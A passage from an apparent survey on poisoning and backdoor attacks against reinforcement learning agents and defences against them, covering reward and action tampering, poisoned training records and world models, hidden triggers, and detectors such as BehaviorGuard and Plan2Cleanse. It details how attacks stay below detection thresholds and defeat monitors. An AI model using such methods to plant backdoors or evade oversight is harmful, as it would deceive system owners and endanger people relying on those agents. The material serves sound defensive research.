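CTRL produces somewhat different features each time it runs, so the same task came out as vulnerable in some runs and robust in others. For each task, the researchers collected 100 representations of each class and attacked each one for up to 20,000 episodes. They checked whether the adversary's total changes fell below a straight line fitted to the first 500 time steps and, separately, whether the learner ended up behaving as the adversary wanted.

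| Task | Predicted vulnerable: attack succeeded (cost / behaviour) | Predicted robust: attack failed (cost / behaviour) |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% / 100% | 94% / 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% / 98% | 92% / 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% / 97% | 95% / 93% |

The predictions were right in 97 to 100% of the vulnerable cases and 88 to 95% of the robust ones. The results for the robust cases are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers used an attack built from their own test, and its failure does not show that a different attack would fail. The criteria are also crude. Total changes can drop below an early straight line and still grow in proportion to time later, and a Half-Cheetah counted as running backwards if its average speed was negative.

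A larger problem is that "robust" describes the learned linear model. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues say the theorem may guarantee nothing about the original environment, yet their conclusion states more confidently that the test accurately predicts attack success in the original environments. The same task, Half-Cheetah, appeared in both classes, so the prediction applies to a particular set of features, and an owner who retrained them would have to run the test again. The researchers also stopped CTRL early to get enough variety, since its representations grow more alike as training converges. The even split between the two classes is therefore weak evidence of how a fully trained representation would be classified.

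The test is most sensitive to errors in the features. In a separate experiment on artificial linear MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers added noise to the test's inputs. Noise in the transition probabilities never changed the result. Noise in the reward weights hardly affected clear cases, but when the margin was within 0.1 of zero, accuracy fell from 94% at the lowest noise level to 60% at the highest. Noise in the features, which CTRL has to estimate, often reversed the result even at low levels.

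### Low cost is not low detectability

Several of these papers treat an attack as stealthy if it interferes little. Rakhsha and colleagues assume that the adversary minimises its interference to avoid detection. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) limits how many rewards the adversary changes and by how much, "to ensure stealthiness". Its attacks made several widely used deep learning algorithms learn poor policies by altering rewards at a small fraction of training steps. The attacks required no knowledge of the algorithm or of how the environment works.

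Yet attacks with the same cost can leave very different amounts of evidence, because the evidence from a change grows with the square of the change's size. Suppose again that hourly earnings on the machine are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4, and that a monitor knows this distribution. The three attacks in the table each have a cost of 100.

| Change per altered hour | Hours altered | Total evidence (nats) |
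|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 100 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 31 |

A CUSUM test that allows one false alarm per 10,000 hours needs about 9.2 nats, so it would probably catch the last attack but miss the first two. The first is too weak to change the agent's policy, but the second, which is the attack from the start of this section, makes "always fast" the best policy.

It is a strong assumption here that the monitor knows what actions should earn, because an agent that is still learning does not yet know this. Timing also helps the adversary, because most of the false rewards arrive early, while the agent is still trying careful running. After the agent switches to fast running, its records fill up with genuine rewards, so an owner who checks only the recent ones will find almost nothing altered.

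## Altered actions and transitions in training data

An attacker can do lasting harm by changing an agent's actions while it is still learning, because the agent records each outcome under the action it chose instead of the one carried out. Tampering with a fixed policy does not have this lasting effect.

Suppose an adversary again wants the agent controlling the machine that wears out to run it fast in the good state. As before, always running fast is worth 44 from that state, and running carefully for one hour and fast from then on is worth 44.88. If the hardware runs fast in half of the hours in which the agent chose careful running, the agent's estimate for the careful option settles at 44.44, and if it does so in all of them, at 44. The estimate can go no lower because the machine has only these two settings, so the adversary can at best make the two options tie.

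Suppose the machine also has an idle setting, which earns nothing and causes as much wear as careful running. An idle hour followed by fast running is worth 38.88. By substituting idle hours for careful ones, the adversary can lower the agent's estimate for careful running well below 44, so that the agent comes to prefer fast running. What an adversary can teach the agent through the control channel therefore depends on the worst action already available to the machine. An owner can limit the adversary by disabling settings that the task never needs.

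### Which policies an adversary can teach

Liu and Lai stated this limit as a condition on the target policy. Their process has finitely many states and actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and episodes of H steps. In every state s and at every step h, the target policy must satisfy

V†_h(s) > min over a of Q†_h(s, a)

where V† and Q† are the values when the agent follows the target policy afterwards. In other words, every state must offer some action that is worse than the target action. The smallest gap between the two sides, Δmin, measures how much room the adversary has. With the idle setting, the gap in the good state is 44 − 38.88 = 5.12. In the worn state all settings have the same effect, so the condition strictly fails there, but the agent's choice in that state doesn't matter either.

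If every state has only two actions, the condition rules out every harmful target, because target actions that beat the only alternative in every state already make up the best policy. The adversary therefore needs at least one state with three or more actions.

Liu and Lai warn that the cost may grow in proportion to time if the condition fails. They also explain why an adversary gains little by interfering with the target action. If it swapped the effects of the best action and the target action, the learner would adopt the target policy, but the environment would still execute the best one. The owner would therefore lose nothing, even though the adversary would have to interfere at almost every step.

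### What it costs

As with altered rewards, the learner's regret limits how much an adversary that knows the process has to change. The expected number of changed actions is at most the regret divided by Δmin, so for a no-regret learner it grows more slowly than the number of steps.

An adversary that starts with no knowledge of the process or the learner must first find out which actions are worst. Liu and Lai proved that the number of actions it alters still grows sublinearly with time. Their bound is about H times the bound for an informed adversary, plus a term that grows with the logarithm of time. While the adversary is searching, its substitutions vary, so the same command has different effects in different episodes. The proof therefore assumes that the learner does well compared with the best policy for each episode separately, which ordinary no-regret guarantees don't promise. For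 UCB-H, a form of Q-learning that favours actions it has seldom tried, they proved directly that the number of altered actions grows only logarithmically.

They simulated UCB-H and two other efficient learners in a ring of ten states with five possible moves, for a billion episodes of ten steps. The number of changed actions grew logarithmically for all three learners, and the adversary without prior knowledge did nearly as well as the informed one. These simulations are better evidence than the theorems of how many actions the attack changes, because the logarithmic term in the general bound comes to more than 11 billion changed actions in this environment, even with the most favourable gap, while the experiment had only 10 billion steps.

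Many control problems have continuous actions, such as braking force. A learner will almost never pick exactly the force the adversary wants, so *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lets the adversary accept any action within a set distance of the target. The best policy within that range must again not be the worst available. The amount of tampering needed grows more slowly than the number of training steps, and the attack also worked in experiments on three common deep learning algorithms (DDPG, PPO and TD3). A wider range can reduce the tampering needed, because it may contain a better policy, with a larger gap between it and the worst one.

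### When one kind of change is not enough

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, found that an adversary's ability to induce any target policy in any process depends on whether rewards are bounded.

Their counterexample has two states and two actions, "stay" and "switch". Staying earns 0.25 in the first state and 0.6 in the second, and switching earns 1 in either. An episode lasts two steps. The adversary wants the agent always to stay, and it may interfere only when the agent switches. All rewards, true or false, must lie between 0 and 1.

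From the first state, staying twice earns 0.5. The rival plan is to switch and then stay, which earns 1 + 0.6.

- An adversary that controls only rewards can cut the 1 to 0. It can't touch the 0.6, which the agent earns by staying, so the rival plan still wins by 0.6 to 0.5.
- An adversary that controls only actions can stop the switch from happening. Both plans then earn 0.5, which is a tie.
- An adversary that controls both can take away the better state and the immediate reward, and staying wins.

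Rangi and colleagues list reward-only and action-only attacks on bounded rewards as "infeasible", but their theorem shows only that each fails for some process and some target. The theorem is consistent with Liu and Lai's result, because always staying is the worst policy in this example and Liu and Lai's condition excludes it. The theorem also depends on the rule that the adversary leaves target actions alone. Without that rule, the adversary could raise the reward for staying, with an attack cost that grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

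An adversary who can change both actions and rewards can induce any suboptimal target policy without knowing the process. Against a learner whose regret after T episodes is of order √T, the number of changed actions and the total change in rewards are also of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound is inversely proportional to the lowest average reward of any target action, so it is weakest when a target action earns almost nothing on average.

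If rewards are unbounded, the adversary can succeed by changing only the rewards. In the example, a false reward of −0.2 for switching lowers the rival plan to 0.4. Rangi and colleagues proved that an adversary can induce any suboptimal target this way, again with a total change of order √T. It doesn't have to learn the transition probabilities, because it can make a reward so low that the action looks bad wherever it leads. The more steps remain in the episode, the lower that reward has to be, so some false rewards may lie far outside the normal range. If the owner rejects such values, the adversary is back in the bounded setting.

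The same pattern appears with several learners. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that attacks on only actions or only rewards are limited, and presents a successful attack that changes both.

### Why the square root matters

Total corruption of order √T is a share of training that shrinks toward zero as training lengthens, and no attack can guarantee success against every efficient learner with a lower order. Rangi and colleagues base this limit on a learner designed to withstand corruption, from *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Its regret is of order √T + C², where C is the total corruption. Over a million episodes, C = 100 adds about 10,000 to the regret, which is small, but C = 1,000 adds about a million, which makes the guarantee worthless. An adversary therefore needs total corruption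 of about √T to redirect this learner.

This is consistent with the result that a logarithmic amount of corruption can mislead UCB-H, which has no such protection. A learner can be very efficient on clean data and still be misled by very little corruption. Even the robust learner's protection is limited, since a thousand changes in a million episodes may be enough to defeat its guarantee.

### Stored records of how a system behaves

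An adversary that edits stored data is no longer limited to what the available actions can produce. Suppose the operator estimates the chance of wear from records of 1,000 careful hours, 100 of which left the machine worn. Changing the next state to worn in another 123 records would raise that count to 223 and make "always fast" the best policy under the estimate. The edited records describe a setting that earns 6 and wears the machine with probability 0.223, and no real setting does this.

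An operator who already knew that the chance of wear was 0.1 would notice the problem at once, because 223 breakdowns is about 13 standard deviations above the expected number. They could not detect it from the file alone, since a machine could really wear out this often.

Russo (2022), in *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems*, studied what an owner can detect from such a file in a system of the form

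x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t

Here x is the state, u the control input and w random noise. The owner estimates the unknown matrices A and B by least squares, choosing the values that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors. Many controllers designed from data rely on this estimate.

In a one-dimensional example with A = 0.7 and B = 0.5, an attacker replaces the recorded inputs with unrelated random numbers from the same distribution. The inputs look normal on their own, but the estimate of B goes to zero as the record grows, as though the controls did nothing. A partial F-test can reveal this by checking whether the inputs help predict the next state. With 1,000 entries, its statistic was 233 on clean data and 0.15 on poisoned data. A second test can check whether the variance of the prediction errors (the residuals) has risen. Here it rises from 1 to 1.25 because the effect of the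 true inputs now looks like noise.

A third test checks for correlation between successive residuals. Each stored state is the result of one step and the starting point of the next, so a false value affects two residuals in a row.

On a four-dimensional system with 200 entries, an attack limited only in the size of its changes was easy to detect from its residuals, even when the limit was tight. Russo then considered corruption that also kept the residual variance, the residual correlations and the F-statistic close to their clean values. With 500 entries and each quantity allowed to change by 5%, the average error was about 2 in A and 0.15 in B. An error of 2 is large, since a one-dimensional system is stable only if A lies between −1 and 1.

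The corrupted data showed no anomaly in the residual and correlation tests, partly because the attack was designed to satisfy them. It also passed an outlier check based on leverage, a measure of how unusual each entry is, which the attack was not designed to satisfy. The adversary in this experiment could read and alter the whole record, and the experiment measured error in the model, not the performance of a controller built from it. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) partly addresses the effect on controllers by proving that altered state records alone can lead to a controller that makes the real system unstable.

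Russo suggests watermarking or encrypting the data. Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026) give a stronger reason for such protection in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*. They prove that if an adversary can change the unprotected part of a record arbitrarily, the owner cannot detect the attack from the dataset alone, and the unprotected part is useless for worst-case guarantees. Their controller starts with only the protected data, uses live measurements to reconstruct part of the missing record, and then returns to using all outputs. Under certain conditions, it matches a standard predictive controller after a finite time.

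### Poisoned world models

A world model learns to predict what will happen after each action. An agent can use one to compare plans before acting. Errors accumulate over the steps of a plan, and the agent picks whichever plan looks best, so a slightly wrong model can lead it to choose badly.

Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, poisoned the data used to update world models. Their main victim model, TD-MPC2, was trained on a million clean transitions and then updated with 5,000 new ones. The adversary knew the model and could alter the recorded next state in at most 10% of the new transitions.

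They measured stealth with two relative prediction errors. Data deviation is the error of the original, clean model on the new data, which an owner can check before training. Model deviation is the error of the updated model once it is in use. The table shows six of their twelve tasks, with clean figures listed before poisoned ones.

| Task | Return | Loss | Data deviation | Model deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
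| Dog, running | 637 / 478 | 25% | 5.1% / 5.2% | 5.2% / 6.4% |
| Hand, twirling a pen | 3,574 / 2,771 | 22% | 5.6% / 5.6% | 5.7% / 10.1% |
| Robot arm, soccer | 1,724 / 1,479 | 14% | 4.6% / 5.1% | 3.3% / 6.4% |
| Humanoid, walking | 868 / 775 | 11% | 9.0% / 9.0% | 9.2% / 11.0% |
| Robot arm, pushing | 1,784 / 1,641 | 8% | 8.0% / 8.1% | 8.0% / 17.1% |
| Cheetah, running | 838 / 806 | 4% | 2.8% / 3.4% | 2.6% / 3.6% |

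The average loss across all twelve tasks was about 13%. In two of them, pushing and stacking cubes, a comparison attack aimed at a randomly distorted model did more damage than the optimised attack.

The data deviation barely changed in most tasks, but it is an average over 5,000 entries, at least 4,500 of them genuine. If the error on the altered entries tripled, the average would rise by only a fifth, about the increase seen in the cheetah task. The model deviation rose more clearly and doubled in the pushing task. Hu and colleagues do not claim that the poisoned model is indistinguishable from a clean one. They point out that a check at this stage comes late, since the agent may already have done harm.

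They also tried a CUSUM test on the prediction errors along each stored trajectory. Its AUROC was 0.52 for walking and 0.51 for pushing, hardly better than guessing. Against a less cautious attack on the pushing task, the AUROC rose to 0.86. The walking result is based on only ten clean and ten poisoned trajectories. The test scored each trajectory separately, so it could not combine weak evidence across the dataset.

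A defence called TRIM made the damage worse. Before each update, it dropped the 20% of transitions with the largest prediction errors. In walking runs with a less cautious attack than the one in the table, the return was 521 without TRIM and 183 with it, compared with 866 for a clean model. Hu and colleagues suspect that TRIM removed mostly genuine transitions. If it removed only genuine ones, the poisoned share would rise from 10% to 12.5%, and the model would lose its most unusual genuine examples.

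With the number of altered transitions fixed at 500, enlarging the dataset with clean data from 5,000 to 25,000 transitions raised the victim's return from 521 to 679. The attack was also weaker when each false state had to be the same in both transitions that contained it. In a preliminary test, an adversary with access only to a different model, trained on one task, still lowered the victim's average return by 17 to 19% on two tasks, although returns varied widely between episodes.

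### Low cost, small changes and passing a test

These papers limit very different things, and only some of the limits concern detection.

| Work | What the adversary keeps low | Detection tests |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Lai | Number of changed actions | None |
| Luo and colleagues | Number of changed actions | None |
| Rangi and colleagues | Number of changed actions and total change in rewards | None |
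| *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* | Size of changes to rewards and transitions, using only next states that can really occur | None |
| Russo | Size of changes and several test statistics | Residual variance, correlation, F-test, leverage |
| Hu and colleagues | Share of altered transitions and their prediction error | Prediction error, CUSUM |

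The first three works limit only the attack's cost. On the machine with an idle setting, the adversary interferes less and less often, but each idle hour earns 0 instead of the 6 expected from careful running. If hourly earnings have a standard deviation of 4, each altered hour gives 1.1 nats of evidence. An owner who knows the normal earnings and accepts one false alarm per 10,000 hours would detect the attack after about eight altered hours, however slowly its cost grows. The attack in the fourth work avoids impossible transitions, but possible transitions can still occur too often.

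The criteria used by Russo and by Hu and colleagues are closer to what an owner would check, but an attack that passes a chosen set of tests might still be detected by a better one. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) defines stealth by one specific detection statistic. It argues that limiting the size of the changes can also understate the threat, because this excludes attacks that change the data substantially without affecting that statistic. None of these works bounds the evidence available to the best possible test, as the information rate does for a fixed policy.

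## Hidden triggers in poisoned agents

The attacks described so far worsen an agent's everyday performance, so an owner who watches the results may notice them. A backdoor makes the agent behave badly only when a particular signal, the trigger, is present. The trigger can be a mark in a camera image, an odd sensor reading or an opponent's series of moves in a game.

Training can produce such an agent because a policy can respond differently to any two observations it can distinguish. Suppose the machine that wears out has a warning lamp that almost never lights. The learning algorithm treats "good, lamp dark" and "good, lamp lit" as separate states with separate action values. If an adversary poisons only the records with the lamp lit, the agent can learn to run the machine fast when the lamp is lit and still learn the correct values for when it is dark. In a neural network, the two cases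 share most of their parameters, so the poisoning can also have some effect on behaviour when the lamp is dark.

### Attack success and preserved value

Rathbun and colleagues score a backdoor on two quantities. The first is attack success, the probability that the poisoned policy takes the adversary's target action when the trigger is present, averaged over states:

attack success = average over s of π⁺(target action | s with trigger)

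The second is how much the poisoning changes the policy's value when there is no trigger:

change in value = average over s of |V⁺(s) − V(s)|

Here π⁺ and V⁺ belong to the poisoned policy, and V belongs to a clean one. The adversary wants the first quantity near 1 and the second near 0.

An ordinary test measures only how the agent performs without its trigger. If the trigger is a lamp that lights by chance once in 10,000 hours, a test of 1,000 hours has a 90% chance of never seeing it lit. Even if it lit, one hour of fast running would earn 8 instead of 6, and nobody would complain. The same agent can also perform very differently with and without its trigger. In *UNIDOOR* (2025), an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft averaged 238 points without its trigger and −859 with it, which is far worse than acting at random.

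*Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap when the adversary could change only the stored rewards and knew neither the learning algorithm nor the environment's dynamics. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents lost 2.18% of their performance on a simulated one-legged robot and 4.59% on a two-legged one. An owner could easily attribute losses this small to an unlucky training run. With the trigger, the agents lost up to 82% and 71%, respectively.

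### What a range check achieved

A range check catches the earlier backdoor attacks because their false rewards lie far outside the natural range. Rathbun and colleagues also explain why those attacks needed such large rewards. Suppose one action leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, while the adversary's target action ends the episode with no reward. With γ = 0.9, the first action is worth 9. An adversary who can change only the immediate reward must shift it by more than 9 to make the target action look better. With γ = 0.99, the shift must be more than 99.

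Many learning programs already clip rewards to a fixed range, mainly to keep training stable. Clipping to the range 0 to 1 limits the adversary to shifting the comparison by at most 1, so in this example the attack fails for any γ above 0.5.

Rathbun and colleagues then showed that a different attack can succeed while keeping every reward inside the natural range. They proved that, under their model of the attack, the best policy takes the target action whenever the trigger appears and remains optimal on the ordinary task. The table shows attack success for the new attack and two earlier ones, TrojDRL and SleeperNets, when all three must keep rewards within that range.

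| Task | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert (Atari) | 23% | 56% | 100% |
| Frogger (Atari) | 4% | 0% | 100% |
| Pacman (Atari) | 14% | 11% | 100% |
| Breakout (Atari) | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Driving a robot car safely | 54% | 87% | 100% |
| Defending a computer network | 6% | 0% | 93% |
| Merging on a motorway | 1% | 2% | 62% |

The range limit did not stop the earlier attacks in every task. In Breakout they worked almost perfectly, probably because a player can stand still for several steps without penalty, so even a small false reward is enough. The motorway task was the hardest to poison. Rathbun and colleagues suggest this is because its rewards are never negative, agents learn it quickly, and a crash ends the episode at once. They take this as a hint that a task's design can give some protection.

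The new attack altered between 0.1% and 10% of training steps, depending on the task. In the network task, lowering the share from 1% to 0.5% cut the attack's success from 93% to 31%. The attack also relies on a strong assumption, that the adversary can rewrite the states, actions and rewards in the agent's stored records before the agent learns from them. An owner who kept a second log out of the adversary's reach could detect the changes by comparing it with the agent's records, though the paper does not test this. The paper recommends isolating training systems from outsiders.

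Reward checks also miss attacks that leave the rewards unchanged. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes a backdoor that needs no access to rewards. The backdoor matched the success of reward-changing attacks in tasks with a fixed list of actions, outperformed them in tasks with continuous actions, and carried over to real robots. Tests on whole sequences of rewards can look for subtler tampering than a range check can, but they also work only if the tampering affects the rewards.

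### Backdoors from suppliers

Owners often train agents with other people's software or download a finished agent. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks on both practices in six Atari games. In the first, the adversary compromised a software component used in training. In the second, the adversary altered a finished model without access to training data.

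Retraining, the usual remedy, fails against a compromised component because each retraining runs through the same component and restores the backdoor, even if the owner has changed the network's design. This assumes that the owner keeps using the same software, so retraining with independently obtained software should prevent the backdoor from returning.

Agents trained with the bad component kept 76% to 100% of normal performance, and models altered after training kept 85% to 100%. An owner with a trustworthy reference score might notice a loss as large as the 24% seen in the game Seaquest.

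A third route is through the agent's training partner. Agents that learn competitive or cooperative tasks often train with policies supplied by others, and *Fox in the Henhouse*, presented in 2026, shows that such a partner can implant a backdoor through its actions alone. With 3% of the data corrupted, attack success peaked above 90% and the victim's returns fell by 80%.

### A test on a physical robot

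Most of this evidence comes from simulations in which the adversary controls everything the agent observes. A real robot usually has several sensors, and an adversary who can put an object in front of the camera cannot also set the laser rangefinder's readings. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested how this limit affects backdoors on a small wheeled robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles.

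| Agent | Reached the goal, no trigger | Did what the adversary wanted, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.1% | – |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% |
| BadRL, another earlier attack | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| Huang and colleagues' attack | 89.1% | 83.5% |

SleeperNets reached 100% in simulated Breakout but only 21% here. A second sensor that the adversary can't tamper with therefore gives some protection, but the last row shows that an adversary who plans for the sensor can overcome most of that protection. All the runs used one indoor setting with fixed obstacles.

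The table also shows that an ordinary test would help little. An owner would need roughly 3,500 runs of each robot to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 91.1% and 89.1% at the usual 5% significance level. Even after detecting it, the owner couldn't tell whether it came from a backdoor or a slightly less lucky training run.

### Earlier defences and how they failed

If a backdoored policy behaved exactly like a clean one whenever its trigger was absent, watching it during those times would not reveal the backdoor. A defender would then have to look inside the model, set off the backdoor deliberately, clean the inputs, or wait for the trigger to appear and react quickly. Earlier work has tried each of these approaches.

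The first defences came from image recognition. *TrojanWorld* (2026) describes how Neural Cleanse reconstructs possible triggers and looks for suspiciously small ones. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on ordinary inputs, then retrains the network on trusted data. *TrojanWorld* also extends hidden triggers to agents that plan with a learned world model.

Researchers then designed defences for reinforcement learning. A method from 2022, often called Provable Defense, uses clean observations to identify the patterns in normal inputs, then removes everything else from each new observation. BIRD (2023) and SHINE (2024) reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the policy to ignore it. PolicyCleanse (2023), made for competitive games, trains a second agent to act in ways that make the victim fail.

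Rathbun and colleagues tested the input-cleaning defence against their own attack. At a suitable setting, it cut attack success to 18% and the agent still scored well. Against an adversary who had prepared for the cleaning, no setting gave both low attack success and good returns. The defence's guarantee depends on assumptions about the trigger, and an adversary need not choose a trigger that meets them. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) nevertheless applies the same idea, separating normal patterns from abnormal ones, to agents that manage radio networks.

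The defences BIRD and SHINE did badly against models that Vyas and colleagues had altered after training. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, both defences restored agents poisoned by TrojDRL to about 20, but left the altered models at about −20 whenever the trigger appeared. Vyas and colleagues recommend checking where software and models come from, monitoring agents while they run, and examining neuron activity as well as inputs.

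### BehaviorGuard: monitoring action probabilities

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, bet that backdoored policies are never quite identical to clean ones. To make sure the backdoor fires, they argue, training has to bend the policy's action probabilities, and traces of this remain even when there is no trigger. Their monitor gives each step a drift score:

drift = ½ × sum over actions of [(p − μ)/σ]²

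Here p is the probability the policy now gives to an action, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs. Suppose the machine's agent normally gives "careful" a probability of 0.95 and "fast" 0.05, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. An ordinary hour scores 1 on average, while an hour at 0.85 and 0.15 scores 25, even if the agent chooses "careful".

To judge a whole run, the monitor combines the average drift with the share of steps whose scores are rare in clean runs. It flags the run if the result exceeds the 95th percentile of clean runs, so it also flags about one clean run in twenty. A separate rule corrects actions during the run. After five suspicious steps in a row, the system half the time replaces the agent's action with the most common one at the same point in clean runs.

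The defender needs the action probabilities and a set of clean runs, but doesn't need rewards, knowledge of the trigger or retraining. The clean runs are harder to obtain. If they come from the suspect policy, the baseline includes any distortion present without the trigger, and the monitor can detect only a change when the trigger appears. To find a dormant backdoor, the defender needs runs from a policy already known to be clean.

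The tests covered four Atari games, three competitive games between simulated robots, and two cooperative learning algorithms. The monitor's AUROC was above 0.90 in every Atari game. The table shows how well the correction worked in five of the tests, with scores in the first three rows and percentages of games won in the last two.

| Test | Unattacked | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, BehaviorGuard | Attacked, SHINE |
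|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 33 | 518 | 571 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 141 | 1,656 | – |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 18.2 | 17.9 |
| Simulated sumo | 33.0% | 15.9% | 36.6% | 35.8% |
| Cooperative task (QMIX) | 99.1% | 21.9% | 96.9% | 98.6% |

Scores above the unattacked level are weak evidence of improvement, since Breakout scores had a standard deviation of more than 100. The results against the in-range attack of Rathbun and colleagues are more informative. Yu and colleagues measured recovery from this attack on a scale where 0 is the poisoned score and 1 is the clean score. BehaviorGuard reached 1.09, SHINE 0.72 and BIRD 0.64. The older defences look for abnormal rewards, which this attack does not produce.

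Calibration took 19 minutes. A further 1,000 episodes took 16 minutes, compared with 14 minutes for the unprotected agent. SHINE took almost seven hours in total, and BIRD took about 80 minutes.

Yu and colleagues did not test an adversary who trains the backdoor to keep drift low, although publishing the drift score gives adversaries a reason to do so. Recovery was also less stable when the backdoor caused erratic actions instead of one fixed action. The correction is crude because it chooses a replacement action by elapsed time rather than by the situation. That can work in a game that starts the same way every time, but in traffic, what a car usually did 40 seconds into a journey is a poor guide to what it should do now. The researchers expect that new opponents or an updated policy may require recalibration.

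### Plan2Cleanse: searching for the trigger

Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, take the opposite approach and try to set the backdoor off before an adversary does. The defender needs a simulator in which to run the agent, but no clean data and no access to the model's parameters. The search uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method familiar from game-playing programs:

1. From some state in the simulator, try a possible input, such as an opponent's move.
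2. Let the agent respond, and record how much reward it loses.
3. Spend more of the remaining trials near the inputs that hurt it most, and some on untried ones.
4. Replay the most damaging sequences to confirm that they reliably cause the failure.

The tests covered two competitive robot games, a simulated mobile network and two Atari games. In the robot games and the mobile network, the trigger was a sequence of actions or signals. For these, the researchers counted how often a search of up to 1,000 episodes found at least one working trigger.

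| Task | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robots | 3% | 61% | 99.7% |
| Four-legged robots | 59% | 60% | 95% |
| Network, backdoor fires readily | 1% | 95% | 94% |
| Network, backdoor fires sometimes | 2% | 48% | 91% |
| Network, backdoor fires rarely | 2% | 12% | 74% |

The whole procedure reported no triggers when run on clean agents. This check matters because a search for damaging inputs could also find ordinary weaknesses that nobody planted. Random search did about as well as PolicyCleanse on the four-legged robots, so that backdoor was evidently easy to find by chance.

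The last row is the most worrying. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss rare triggers and suggest repeating it from different random starts. Three independent searches would cut the chance of a miss from 26% to about 2%, but the repeats are probably not independent, since a trigger that is hard to reach in one search is likely to be hard to reach in the next.

Once the search has found a trigger, the system checks whether each input is close to it. If so, the system simulates several alternative actions a few steps ahead and executes the best one. Otherwise it does not intervene. In the two-legged game, this raised the win rate under attack from 35% to 53%, compared with 40% for PolicyCleanse and 47% for a clean agent. In the four-legged game, the win rate reached only 31%, compared with 40% for PolicyCleanse. In Pong, it raised the attacked agent's score from 0.03 to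 0.95, on a scale where 1 is a perfect result.

The search took little computation, averaging 46 simulated steps per trigger in the two-legged game and 384 in the four-legged one. Correcting actions took more, about 2,000 simulated steps per action in the robot games. In the network task, each correction took only 50 steps and 26 milliseconds, fast enough for a controller that must respond within a second.

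In Atari games, the method searched only for a small patch in a single image, so the results do not show whether it can find image triggers spread over several frames. The search would also miss a backdoor whose harm neither lowers reward nor causes a failure that the defender has defined in advance.

### Comparing the defences

*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) is a compromise between these two methods. Its detector needs a clean environment in which to record the agent, but not the agent's parameters or action probabilities. It fits a statistical model that includes uncertainty estimates, and flags steps where the agent's behaviour is unlike anything recorded. It scores each step as it happens, whereas SHINE, according to Guo and Huang, needs a complete episode first. Its average AUROC over seven games was about 0.86, both for triggers in the image and for triggers formed by an opponent's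 actions. If the scores follow bell curves, a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary steps would catch about 45% of triggered ones. This would make the detector useful for choosing which runs to inspect, but too unreliable for deciding when to stop a robot.

| Defence | Needs | Changes the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD | Model parameters, clean data | Yes |
| SHINE | Model parameters | Yes |
| Provable Defense | Clean observations | No |
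| BehaviorGuard | Action probabilities, clean runs | No |
| PolicyGuard | A clean environment | No |
| Plan2Cleanse | A simulator | No |

Published scores are a poor guide for choosing among these defences. In Yu and colleagues' tests, Provable Defense lowered an unattacked Breakout agent's score from 445 to 212, which would make the defence useless. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it was the best of four defences on attacked agents in both Atari games, and lowered an unattacked Breakout agent's score by only about 6%. Chen and colleagues also tried to include SHINE, the strongest rival in Yu and colleagues' comparison, but could not reproduce its published results even after writing to its first author.

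The tests of BehaviorGuard and Plan2Cleanse also did not include a physical robot or the kind of models altered after training that defeated BIRD and SHINE. Both methods judge an agent by its behavior rather than how it was trained, so they might well work on altered models. On a physical robot, Plan2Cleanse would depend on how closely its simulator matched the robot's sensor readings.

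## Finding corrupted rewards and training data

Most defences against backdoors examine an agent after it has learned the wrong behaviour. An owner who finds false rewards or edited records during training can discard them before they do harm, but a learning agent is harder to monitor than one with a fixed policy.

A learning agent's behaviour changes even when nothing is wrong. When it learns to use careful running on the machine that wears out, the chance of wear per good hour falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and a CUSUM test set up for the old behaviour would raise a false alarm. The owner can avoid this by testing each state-action pair separately, because the policy affects how often a pair occurs but not what follows it. The monitor still has no normal distribution for comparison, because nobody yet knows what each action should earn. If the tampering began with the first record, there is also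 no clean period from which to estimate one.

### Testing rewards for consistency

The simplest setting is a bandit, which amounts to an MDP with one state. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) proposed a detector that works without knowing what any action should earn. It uses a test of homogeneity to check whether all the rewards from one action could have come from a single distribution.

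After n rewards from an action, the monitor takes their average and adds a margin of β(n) on either side:

β(n) = σ × √[(2/n) × ln(π²Nn²/(3δ))]

Here N is the number of actions, σ measures the noise in the rewards, and δ is the false-alarm probability that the owner accepts. The monitor keeps every interval it has computed for the action and raises the alarm when no single value lies in all of them. Without tampering, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every action's true average stays inside all of that action's intervals. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most δ however long the run lasts, whereas a CUSUM test always raises a false alarm eventually.

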